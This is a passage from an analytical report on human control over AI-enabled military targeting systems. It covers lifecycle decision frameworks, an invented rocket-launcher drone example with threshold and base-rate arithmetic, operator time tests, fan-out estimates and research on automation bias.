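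Design and development come next. Teams turn users' needs into requirements and divide functions between people and the machine, and Boardman and McNeish think this stage may have the greatest effect on what people can do later. HFM-330 drafted sample requirements from the six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team had proposed. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with a measurable figure, such as eight seconds. The person who chooses that figure belongs on the list because they decide how long every future operator will have.

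Testers then usually check the system against its requirements and the law. Boardman and McNeish want them to also assess the human role across the full range of intended uses, and to examine the system in combination with others, because combined systems may behave in ways that none of them did alone. The analyst should identify the conditions that testers left out and the person who accepted the system despite its known faults.

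The fourth stage covers training, rehearsal and mission planning. Operators and commanders learn what the system can and cannot do, and planners adapt its limits to a particular theatre. Whoever writes the morning briefing belongs in this stage. During mission execution, commanders and operators intervene in real time or set bounds on the system's area, duration and behaviour. These people should already be on the map of the decision cycle, so the analyst can refer to those entries instead of counting them twice.

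In the last stage, the debrief, people review whether the system worked and was used as intended. Their decisions can affect the next mission but not the one under study. Boardman and McNeish consider this feedback particularly important when a system is new, after engineers retrain its software, and when it moves to a different environment.

*A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), by a research group in the standards body of the engineering association IEEE, divides the lifecycle into nine stages: the period before development; research and development; procurement; testing; education, training and the fitting of the system to its users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement. A separate procurement stage is useful because an armed force that buys finished software takes no part in most of the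 design. Before training begins, its officials' main decisions may be which supplier to choose and which changes to insist on.

The separate stage before development helps identify people who did not know they were working on a weapon. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, point out that AI developers in research or commercial companies may not anticipate that anyone will use their programs in a weapon. Conn and Bode, who helped write the IEEE framework, also note that UNIDIR's detailed chart of human decisions begins when politicians consider using an existing system. In Trabucco's case, an analyst who started at that point would identify the planner but miss the designer.

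IEEE's research group also identified five activities that continue throughout the lifecycle:

- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
- handing over responsibility, accountability and knowledge
- training people and fitting the system to them
- testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
- assessing risks

An activity like testing needs several rows, each with its own date. A record that the system passed its tests is of little use to an investigator if the tests were run two software versions before the accident.

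### Rules, organisations and people

Some influences don't belong to any one stage. In 2020 the United Kingdom submitted a diagram to the UN talks on autonomous weapons that became known as the "sunrise". Its inner layer shows six stages of a weapon's lifecycle, the next gives example activities for each stage, and the outermost shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram can help analysts find touchpoints because it draws attention to people as far from the battlefield as the committee that writes a testing standard. But copying all of it would produce a list of participants, and the analyst would still have to find out what each of them decided.

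Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues proposed a grid in 2021 that separates the kind of control from its timing. Its governance layer consists of rules and institutions, its socio-technical layer of people and organisations working with the machine, and its technical layer of the machine itself. Boardman and McNeish call it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature and fill it with military examples. This table gives a selection of them.

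| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review; national AI policies | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Training; division of functions between people and machine | Operating procedures; recording who is responsible for effects | Incident analysis; reports of failures and misuse |
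| Technical | System requirements; review of training data | Limits on behaviour for a particular mission; monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Use of collected data to retrain later versions |

The grid is most useful for checking an existing list of decisions, with each one placed in its cell. An engineer's list will probably fall mostly in the bottom row, and a lawyer's mostly in the top row. An empty cell may mean that nobody made a decision of that kind, or that the analyst never asked about one. The analyst has to define the columns first, because the grid can cover a system's whole life or a single operation. A commander's limit on tomorrow's flight is set during deployment if the columns cover the system's life, but before deployment if they cover only that flight.

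Trabucco more simply divides the people who exercise control into developers, commanders and operators. Procurement officials and legal reviewers don't fit comfortably into any of these groups, so the division is too coarse to organise a full list. But it is quick to apply, and if one of the groups has no entry, the analyst has almost certainly missed something.

### Advice to practitioners

People who build and use these systems also need to know what to do at each stage. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns that arise at different stages. It concludes that armed forces have to build in human agency from before development through to the review after use, and can't leave it to the end of targeting. "Agency" in the paper means something close to "control"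 in this report.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends 49 practices, grouped by lifecycle stage, and five more that apply throughout. The project, led by the political scientist Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark, based them on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from military, legal, technical and other backgrounds. Eleven of the stage-specific practices concern the period before development, including stating which tasks are unsuitable for AI, defining where and in what circumstances a system is expected to be used, and deciding how long it may run before someone tests it again.

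At later stages, the project advises developers to record gaps in their training data, procurement officials to check that a supplier's priorities have not displaced the buyer's, and testers to bring in independent auditors. Commanders can reduce the tempo of use or have several operators review a targeting decision. After use, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts would help judge whether to keep, pause, update or discontinue the system.

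The AutoPractices Project condenses this into four recommendations, which are setting boundaries early, keeping people at different stages in communication, training everyone involved and not just operators, and turning the practices into concrete local plans. It recommends setting boundaries early because early choices limit what people can do later. The project adds that senior commanders may believe they have more agency than earlier decisions have left them.

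The toolkit records what experienced people recommend, but it doesn't measure whether a force that follows the practices makes fewer mistakes. Many of the practices are also general. One is that designers should balance giving users enough information against overloading them, which few people would dispute. The decision an analyst needs to list is what a particular designer did about that balance, such as showing each vehicle's score but hiding the reasons for it. The toolkit is therefore more useful for working out what to ask about a system than as a template for the answers.

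### Joining the list to the decision cycle

To link the list to the map, the analyst adds a sixth entry for each decision, stating which stage of the decision cycle the decision enters.

Sensor choices affect the "observe" stage and limit what people can decide later. Suppose each pixel of a drone's camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradians. At a distance of 3 kilometres, a pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a person half a metre wide is less than two pixels across. That image has too little detail for even better software or a more careful operator to distinguish a rifle from a spade in the person's hands. Someone could fly the drone closer, but the choice of camera determines how close it must get.

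Training data and labels enter at "orient". Software trained on images of one region may misread vehicles in another, and the AutoPractices Project advises developers to record such limits, along with who selected and labelled the images. The set of labels can matter as much as the images. If the people labelling lorries could choose only "military" or "civilian", they had to put every doubtful lorry into one of those classes. The software then has no category for doubtful cases, and the operator sees a confident label on a vehicle that the labellers had argued about.

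Thresholds, veto windows and defaults come into play at the "decide" step. A threshold determines which objects the operator can consider. Designers can also steer the choice by putting one option first or in a brighter colour, and the AutoPractices Project warns against such nudging. Its *Map of Practices* (2025), a forerunner of the toolkit, includes the principle that AI should not reduce human decisions to a veto or nominal approval. A designer can breach that principle with a default setting, long before anyone operates the system.

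Operating limits apply at the "act" stage. Planners can confine a drone to an area, a period and a list of permitted actions, and can set conditions for aborting. The analyst should record how each limit is enforced. If the drone's software blocks weapon release outside a boundary, the limit holds even when the operator is confused about where the drone is, whereas a boundary that exists only in a written order depends on the operator remembering it under pressure.

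These pairings are typical, but a single decision can affect several stages. A planner who sends a drone into a valley affects both what it observes and where it can act. A designer who leaves the vehicle's surroundings off the operator's screen affects how the operator orients and therefore what the operator decides. Each effect needs its own line in the list, because the person who can correct one may be unable to correct the other.

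Linking the map of the decision cycle to the list of lifecycle decisions also reveals gaps in both. If the map includes a four-second veto window but the list doesn't show who chose that length, the analyst keeps looking for that person. When a listed decision can't be linked to any stage on the map, either the decision made no difference or the map is incomplete.

### A recognition threshold from requirement to review

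An invented example shows the whole procedure. A surveillance drone carries software that looks for rocket launchers. The software gives every large vehicle a score between 0 and 1 and shows the operator the vehicles whose scores reach a threshold. The operator then decides whether to approve a strike.

A ministry official largely determines the threshold without ever having heard of it. The official writes in a requirements document that the software must find at least 90 per cent of launchers, and sets no limit on false alarms. The developer tries two thresholds on a test set of 200 launchers and 2,000 other large vehicles. At 0.80, the software finds 184 launchers (92 per cent) and wrongly flags 40 other vehicles (2 per cent). At 0.90, it finds 168 launchers (84 per cent) and wrongly flags 10 other vehicles. The developer chooses 0.80 because only that threshold meets the requirement.

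The test report states that 82 per cent of alerts were correct, which is true, since 184 of the 224 alerts were launchers. An instructor reads the report and teaches operators that about four alerts in five are right. But the share of correct alerts depends on how common launchers are:

share correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the test set, one vehicle in eleven was a launcher. A planner then sends the drone to a valley where 1,000 large vehicles pass each day and five of them are launchers, so *p* is 0.005. With *d* at 0.92 and *f* at 0.02, 19 per cent of alerts are correct. The operator, who learned in training to expect most alerts to be correct, sees about 25 a day, of which 20 are false.

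The designers let commanders raise the threshold before take-off. At 0.90, the operator would see about nine alerts a day, nearly half correct, but would miss roughly one launcher a day instead of one every two or three days. The planner leaves the setting alone, and two weeks later the operator approves a strike on a mobile crane.

| Stage | Decision and who made it | What it fixes | Evidence | Reversible until |
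|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Official demands 90% detection, with no limit on false alarms | How high the threshold can go | Requirements document | Signing of the contract; afterwards at a price |
| Design | Developer sets 0.80 and lets commanders raise it | Which vehicles reach the screen | Configuration file | Each software release |
| Testing | Test leader uses ten other vehicles for every launcher | The accuracy figure that others repeat | Test report | Acceptance of the system |
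| Training | Instructor teaches that four alerts in five are right | How far operators trust an alert | Course slides | Any refresher course before the mission |
| Mission planning | Planner picks the valley and keeps 0.80 | The number of alerts and the share that are false | Mission order | Take-off, for the threshold |
| Use | Operator approves the strike | The target | Screen recording | Release of the weapon, or later if it can abort |
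| Review | Review board orders retraining | How the next version scores vehicles | Review report | Fielding of the next version |

The threshold affects the part of "decide" where the system produces options for the operator. The test leader's choice of vehicles affects "orient", through the instructor and the operator's expectations. This choice changes nothing in the software, so an analyst who examined only the code would not find it.

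Four out of five alerts were false because of the combination of the official's requirement, the developer's software and the planner's choice of valley, though nobody on the list chose that rate. Only the operator saw its effects every day, but could not change the threshold in flight. A message from the operator to the planner after the first day could have led to a higher threshold on the second.

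The review can introduce a new error. Suppose the board orders retraining with more pictures of cranes, and the developer keeps the threshold at 0.80 because commanders are used to it. The new version gives most vehicles slightly lower scores, so at 0.80 it finds only 174 of the 200 test launchers, or 87 per cent, and no longer meets the requirement. At 0.75 it finds 182 and wrongly flags 16 of the other vehicles. In the valley, a little over a third of alerts would then be correct. A threshold is valid only for the version of the software it was chosen for, so the developer has to choose it again after each retraining, and the analyst has to add a row for that decision.

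### Iteration and retraining

In practice, the stages in the table can overlap and repeat. Developers return to design after a failed test, and commanders ask for changes in the middle of a campaign. Boardman and McNeish describe the lifecycle as a continuous cycle, in which teams may have to redesign and retest a system rapidly in the field. Dorsey and colleagues describe the engineering lifecycle as a linear progression with cyclical processes inside its phases. The linear description fits a warship's hull better than its software, which may change many times while the hull stays the same.

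Whatever order people worked in, the drone was running one version of the software under one set of orders when it fired. The list should therefore cover the decisions in force at that moment, each with the software version it applied to. For a system still in service, the analyst starts a new copy of the list with every significant update and checks which rows have changed.

Fixing the date becomes harder when a system keeps learning after deployment. The AutoPractices Project reports that systems in use will probably go through "tiny AI lifecycles" as they collect and train on new data. It distinguishes offline learning, which stops when development ends, from online learning, which continues in operation and makes behaviour less predictable. With online learning, a certain kind of lorry may score higher on Thursday than it did on Monday without anyone deciding that it should. The list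 should still include the decisions to allow the learning, which data it could use, and how far the scores could drift before an alarm sounded. The project recommends closer monitoring, as well as reviews before and after deployment. An analyst would also want stored copies of the software from different days.

A system may also inherit decisions from a lifecycle that nobody in the armed force can see. For example, a company may train an image-recognition model for farm machinery and sell it to a contractor, who adapts it for a drone. The drone's lifecycle then begins partway through the model's. If the contractor does not know who labelled the original images, the accurate entry in the row for that decision is "unknown".

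### The engineering lifecycle and the social one

Dorsey and colleagues, who include an engineer, a lawyer and two scholars of politics, found that they meant different things by "lifecycle". Engineers use the word for a sequence of phases that bring a system into operation and eventually retire it. The others meant continuing relations among institutions, laws, professional habits and political incentives, which have no agreed order. Dorsey and colleagues want the two views combined from the planning phase onwards, beginning with whether anyone should use the system.

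A list that begins with requirements will omit the people who could have decided against building a system, because a requirements document assumes there will be one. In the launcher example, the ministry might have kept its human photo analysts, who were slower but knew what cranes looked like. The row for that choice would name whoever approved the project, and the evidence might be a budget paper, whether or not it compares the options. The two lifecycles differ less than their vocabulary suggests. IEEE's first stage already includes the rationale for developing a system, and Dorsey and colleagues accept that engineers have their own governance.

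They also warn that lifecycle language can become a checklist that looks like responsible governance but doesn't restrain harmful uses. The five entries offer some protection because they require more than "ethics review: complete", which leaves out what the review fixed in the running system, but a bureaucracy could still fill in all five badly.

Most of the proposed remedies carry knowledge from one stage to another. Bode (2026), in notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, proposes feedback channels between users and people at earlier stages, and a way for users to check a system's output against other intelligence and challenge it. She adds that this depends on the organisation being open to feedback. The operator in the valley needed such a channel, and a planner willing to act on bad news after one day. Conn and Bode recommend repeated contact among policy makers, developers and users as a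 system's capabilities and uses change. Dorsey and colleagues propose adding incident reports and a new assessment after every significant modification.

Conn and Bode also recommend Human Readiness Levels, a nine-point scale of how ready a technology is for people to use, which the US Department of Defense recently adopted. Engineers already use a nine-point scale for whether the technology works. A separate score for human readiness would make it harder to field a drone whose software had passed every test if no one had yet watched an operator handle 25 alerts a day. According to Conn and Bode, initial research suggests that such scales improve attention to the human side of development. This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that operators then make better decisions.

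Bode helped write the IEEE framework, the two 2025 papers and the article with Dorsey, and led the AutoPractices Project, so these sources agree more than independent ones would. The launcher example suggests that their shared emphasis on early stages is plausible, but it shouldn't count as five separate findings. By contrast, Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* locates the main difficulty with AI systems that support targeting decisions less in design or initial assessment than in use, where the volume of targeting data affects the speed and scale of operations.

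How much effort an analyst should spend on each part of the list depends on the system. For a missile that nobody can recall, most of the useful rows will come before launch. For software that proposes targets to a headquarters every day, people continue to decide after fielding how many proposals to review in an hour, whether to raise the threshold, and whether to keep using the software. That last decision is easy to leave out because it seldom produces a document. Its row should name the commander who could have withdrawn the software and give the last date on which withdrawing it would have prevented the strike.

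## Testing whether each person can change the outcome

Being on the map or the list doesn't show that a person could have changed the outcome, so the analyst has to test this separately for each person. For example, the commander who could have withdrawn the software is on the list even if nobody ever told them that most of its alerts were false.

Someone who is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the outcome has only nominal control. Boardman and McNeish call this an illusion of control and warn that organisations may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy. That person can then serve as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

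### NATO's six dimensions

The six dimensions of control that the NATO exploratory team proposed break the question into parts. The invented drone that looks for rocket launchers can illustrate them:

1. Freedom of choice: how many of the possible courses of action are open to the person? The operator can approve or refuse a strike. If the screen offers no way to ask for a second pass over the vehicle, the operator has fewer options than the situation does.
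2. Ability to affect behaviour: can the person change what the system does, either while it runs or by setting bounds beforehand? The planner can raise the threshold before take-off, but the operator cannot change it in flight.
3. Time: can the person take in the information, decide and intervene before it is too late?
4. Understanding of the situation: is the person's picture of events accurate enough for an informed choice? An operator who doesn't know that a construction crew is working in the valley has a gap here.
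5. Understanding of the system: does the person know what state the system is in, where its information comes from, how accurate it is and why it recommends what it does? The operator believes that four alerts in five are correct, when the true figure is about one in five.
6. Ability to predict: can the person tell how the system will behave in different circumstances? A planner with this ability would have expected a flood of false alerts in a valley with few launchers.

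Each dimension is a matter of degree, and the dimensions depend on one another. An operator who has four seconds to read an excellent display will understand little of what it shows. An operator who knows that the software confuses cranes with launchers may need less time for each alert, because they know which features of the vehicle to check.

The same questions apply to people who made their decisions months earlier, though the answers tend to differ. A designer usually has plenty of time and a great deal of power over the system but has to guess at the situation, whereas an operator is more often short of time.

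### Turning the dimensions into requirements

HFM-330 drafted sample requirements for all six dimensions, with bracketed blanks. For example, a system must provide "[sufficient freedom of choice]" for a trained person to affect its behaviour. The group also drafted a requirement that people be able to constrain the system's effects by time, area or permitted action.

Two of the requirements are to understand the current situation and to understand the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision. The second therefore applies mainly to planners and commanders. For example, a commander who sends a drone beyond radio range needs to know what it will probably encounter there, because nobody will be able to correct it.

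Filling in the brackets takes some work. The requirement on the current situation asks for the information a trained person needs for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding. For the launcher drone, a ministry might replace the bracketed phrase with a test: using only the normal display, trained operators shall correctly state whether anyone is within 100 metres of the vehicle in at least 95 per cent of alerts. Testers could then stage alerts in a simulator, where they know the right answers, and count the mistakes.

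Testers need enough alerts to get a meaningful result. An operator who is right only 80 per cent of the time will get ten out of ten about once in nine attempts, so a perfect score on ten alerts proves very little. To be 95 per cent confident that operators meet the standard, testers need 59 correct answers in a row, or no more than one mistake in 93. They should vary the alerts and spread them over many operators, because one skilled operator's results may not represent the whole force.

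A project can also defeat the purpose of a requirement by setting the required figure after testing. If testers find that operators are right 70 per cent of the time and an official then makes 70 per cent the requirement, the system complies, but nobody has learned whether 70 per cent is good enough. The analyst should therefore check whether the project set the figure before testing and how it justified that figure.

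### The time test

HFM-330's time requirement covers understanding, predicting, deciding and acting. With the time it takes to notice the alert and the delay in the communication link added, these become a sum:

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> + *t*<sub>link</sub> ≤ *T*

*T* is the time from the alert to the last moment when an intervention could still prevent the effect. Understanding here includes prediction. The figures below are illustrative and assume an operator who receives a request with fifteen seconds left.

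| Step | Average time (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert and look at the screen | 2 seconds |
| Understand the situation and the drone's state | 7 seconds |
| Decide | 3 seconds |
| Press the button | 1 second |
| Link delay, counting both directions | 1 second |
| Total | 14 seconds |

An average total of 14 seconds leaves the operator one second to spare. If the total varies between alerts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the operator will be too late in about 37 per cent of cases. To be in time in 95 per cent of cases, the operator needs about 19 seconds. Once testers have replaced the invented times with measured ones, the resulting figure could go in the brackets of the time requirement.

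The countdown on the screen may not give the right value for *T*, because it was written for another purpose and may not mark the moment the effect becomes irreversible. Trabucco's drone fired with about a second still on the clock, which made *T* 14 seconds, and the operator in the table would miss that deadline half the time. If the crew could steer the munition away for five seconds after its release, *T* would be 19 seconds. The analyst needs to ask the engineers when the effect becomes irreversible.

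The total time is also worth measuring directly. People often begin to decide while they are still taking in the situation, so the times for separately measured steps can add up to more than the total. In other cases, people go back and look again, which makes the total longer than the sum of the steps.

A person who fails the time test can't control the outcome through that intervention, however good their training or clear the display. Passing the test doesn't establish control, because a person can act quickly and still be mistaken.

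### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured how people react when an automated system signals for help most thoroughly in cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. The researchers then signal the volunteer to take over and time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing another visual task, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. A sound or vibration produced faster takeovers than a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

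Urgency affects how quickly people take control, so it is risky to apply a time measured in one setting to another. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers in an emergency would presumably have been faster, but perhaps because they grabbed the wheel before they knew what was happening.

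Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it pooled average times, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. The analysis also measured how fast people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. In the time test, takeover times therefore account for noticing and acting but may leave out much of the time people need to understand the situation. An analyst who entered a published average as the total would underestimate the time needed, which favors the designer.

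Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together. Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore also tend to make slow drivers' takeover times harder to predict. If the average rises by a second, a designer who adds only a second to the deadline has probably added too little.

Some failures occur without a request for the driver to take over. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of experiments and models, lists these "silent failures" among the factors that significantly influence takeover time, along with the time available, repeated exposure to takeovers and handheld tasks. The driver has to discover a silent failure unaided, so the noticing step has no fixed length. The time test should be run separately for silent failures, because a system that passes it for announced failures may still fail it badly for these.

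### One person, several machines

So far the operator has had one machine to attend to. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person then needs to put it right. The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is

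attention demand = interaction / (interaction + neglect)

and fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect / interaction + 1

With 100 seconds of neglect time and 20 seconds of interaction, each robot needs a sixth of the operator's attention, so one operator can serve six. After the operator leaves the first robot, it runs for 100 seconds, just long enough for the operator to spend 20 seconds on each of the other five.

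Olsen and Goodrich knew that the formula is incomplete. Interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. A designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, which raises fan-out but may not help the mission. People who don't trust a robot also intervene sooner than it needs them to. And an observer can't tell whether an operator looking at the screen is thinking about a particular robot or about something else. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoided this last problem by measuring fan-out and the robots' activity time, then using the equation to calculate interaction effort.

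The estimate of six is valid only if the robots need help one after another, at perfectly even intervals. If they instead need help at random, after 100 seconds on average, and the time to fix each one varies randomly around 20 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 28 seconds before the operator turns to a robot in trouble. On average, about four of the six robots are working properly, compared with five when the intervals are even. The operator is idle for nearly a fifth of the time, but only when no robot needs help.

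Simultaneous alarms are worse, and they can share a cause, such as a storm or a jammed satellite signal that affects all six robots at once. If each alarm must be dealt with within 60 seconds to prevent some irreversible effect, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each will reach only three robots in time. For alarms that may coincide, the safe number of robots is therefore the deadline divided by the interaction time, which is three here, whatever the fan-out.

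Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, adjusted the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect / (interaction + waiting) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of waiting to the example above lowers the answer from six to three. Besides waiting during the interaction itself, a vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Even the adjusted figure is presented as an upper limit, not a prediction.

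To see how much waiting occurs, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated a drone in service. Each person received 90 to 120 minutes of training and then did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Each person used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, another showed it as a timeline, and a third added recommendations for spreading out the work. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

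Waiting reduced the estimated number of drones per operator by between 36 per cent, in the most automated version, and 67 per cent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Cummings and Mitchell recorded an average of 264 seconds in which a drone needed attention while its operator was doing nothing, compared with 35 seconds in queues. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three people per version. The finding that failures to notice caused more waiting than queues did is more useful, because a formula based on workload alone would leave out the time lost to not noticing.

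The paper also cites studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under the basic fan-out formula, they are busy all the time. With a 70 per cent limit, the operator in the example could serve four robots, since four take up two thirds of the operator's time and five take up more than four fifths.

### Watching passively and accepting advice

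Someone with nothing else to do can still fail to notice a drone in trouble. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave the classic explanation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a car navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more of the decision for themselves were less affected. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out the answer to watching a machine produce one.

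This result casts doubt on counting a supervisor as a safeguard. As the machine works better, the supervisor has less to do and may be less prepared when it fails. The safety driver in the 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had this kind of job.

People who pay attention can also err by accepting a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could revise their answers after receiving advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

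People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse by replacing their suspicion with unearned confidence, but the experiment can't show what a course would do because it compared people who already differed in knowledge.

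A more recent trial, reported by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in a 2025 preprint, comes closer to testing that. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had other sources to check it against, so they formally had complete control over the diagnosis.

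A sizeable problem remained after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the problem.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. A military crew or an airline pilot has had months of practice, knows how the machine tends to behave and works with colleagues who may catch a mistake. These differences alone do not establish that the results exaggerate the danger for professionals.

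They may equally understate it. Participants know they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang note, and probably expect something to happen. Researchers also have to make failures common enough to study, as with the errors in half of the doctors' cases. If a crew handles ten recommendations a day and one in a thousand is wrong, the crew will see a wrong one about every hundred days, after roughly a thousand correct ones. An afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce the effect of that long run of correct recommendations on a person's vigilance.

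Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. An analyst can therefore use experiments to identify which failures to look for in a trained crew, but only tests on a particular crew can show how often it will fail with a particular system.

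### Which remedies work

The evidence for interface design is strongest on simple points. In the pooled takeover studies, people responded faster to alerts they could hear or feel than to alerts they could only see. But features meant to help can make performance worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators did worse in the busier session with the version that recommended schedule changes than with the plain timeline, because they fixated on perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones.

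A popular proposal is to give operators explanations of the machine's reasoning. Puscas's study for UNIDIR, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), considers displays that show part of how an AI system reached its conclusion. She regards such efforts as important but warns that they add complexity, which can compromise human control. Explanations also don't help if they take longer to read than the operator has to decide, such as a chart that takes twenty seconds to read when the operator has fifteen.

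Training seems to help most when it includes failures. Drivers who had been through one takeover were quicker at the next. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. The Pakistani trial suggests that general instruction on the weaknesses of AI isn't enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

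Designers can also make people think about a machine's advice, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A military force that adopted such a design should expect its crews to ask for its removal or find ways round it. The design also takes time, so it suits a headquarters that reviews targets overnight better than a ship under attack.

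Giving each person fewer machines is the most direct way to shorten queues, and the arithmetic above strongly supports it, but it does less to prevent failures to notice problems. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom and complacency can also reduce awareness when the workload is light, so an operator with a single drone that never needs attention may be no more likely to notice a problem than one with four. Operators can also share the work. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply queueing theory to small teams of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. A team can handle a cluster of alarms that would overwhelm one pilot, as long as its members know who is dealing with which aircraft.

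### Scoring each person

An analyst still needs a rule for turning the six dimensions into a verdict. A simple one has four steps, applied to each person on the map and the list:

1. Write down the outcome the person would have had to change, and the last moment at which they could have changed it.
2. Run the time test, using slow responses as well as average ones. If the person would usually be too late, score time as 0.
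3. Score each of the other dimensions: 2 if tests or records show that the person had what they needed, 1 if they had part of it or the evidence is weak, and 0 if they lacked it.
4. Take the lowest score. A 0 means nominal control over that outcome, a 1 means doubtful control, and a 2 means real control.

The lowest score matters more than the total because strength in one dimension can't make up for the absence of another. A person who understood the machine perfectly but had no way to stop it would have no control over it, despite scoring ten out of twelve.

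Approval records are poor evidence for a 2. An operator who approved all of the last 2,000 recommendations may have checked each one and found it correct, or may have stopped checking. Testers can distinguish the two by planting wrong recommendations in realistic exercises, without warning, and counting how many the operator rejects. They should also have comparable operators work through the same cases without the machine's advice. If these operators catch 18 of 20 errors and those with the advice catch 11, the advice has led operators to miss seven errors that people could have caught without it.

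The table scores two people in the launcher example on whether they could have prevented the strike on the crane. For illustration, we assume the operator had a full minute for each alert.

| Dimension | Operator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | 2: could approve or refuse | 2: could choose another area or threshold |
| Ability to affect behaviour | 2: no strike without approval | 2: settings could be changed before take-off |
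| Time | 2: a minute per alert | 2: days |
| Understanding of the situation | 1: one camera view | 1: knew the valley, but not how rare launchers were |
| Understanding of the system | 0: believed that four alerts in five were right | 0: relied on the same test report |
| Ability to predict | 1: knew what approval would do, but not that cranes scored highly | 0: expected mostly correct alerts |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

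The planner and the operator both had nominal control, even though the operator had to consent to every strike and had enough time to refuse. The scores also show what to fix. More time or another button would have changed nothing, but correcting a slide in the training course would have raised the operator's lowest score. Seeing the operator's count of false alerts from the first day could have raised the planner's lowest score.

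## Judging whether decisions made in advance count as control

The operator in the launcher example could at least refuse a strike. Suppose the ministry replaces that drone with one that flies beyond radio range, searches for launchers by itself and attacks any vehicle that scores above the threshold. After take-off, nobody can refuse a strike, change a setting or call the drone back. People still choose the software, the threshold, the search area and the length of the flight, but only before the drone detects any vehicles. Can such choices put the strike under human control?

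The definition of human control allows for decisions made in advance, since a planner who halves the search area changes what the drone can hit. But the choice must also be informed, so the planner would have to know in the evening what will be in the valley the next afternoon.

### The case for control in advance

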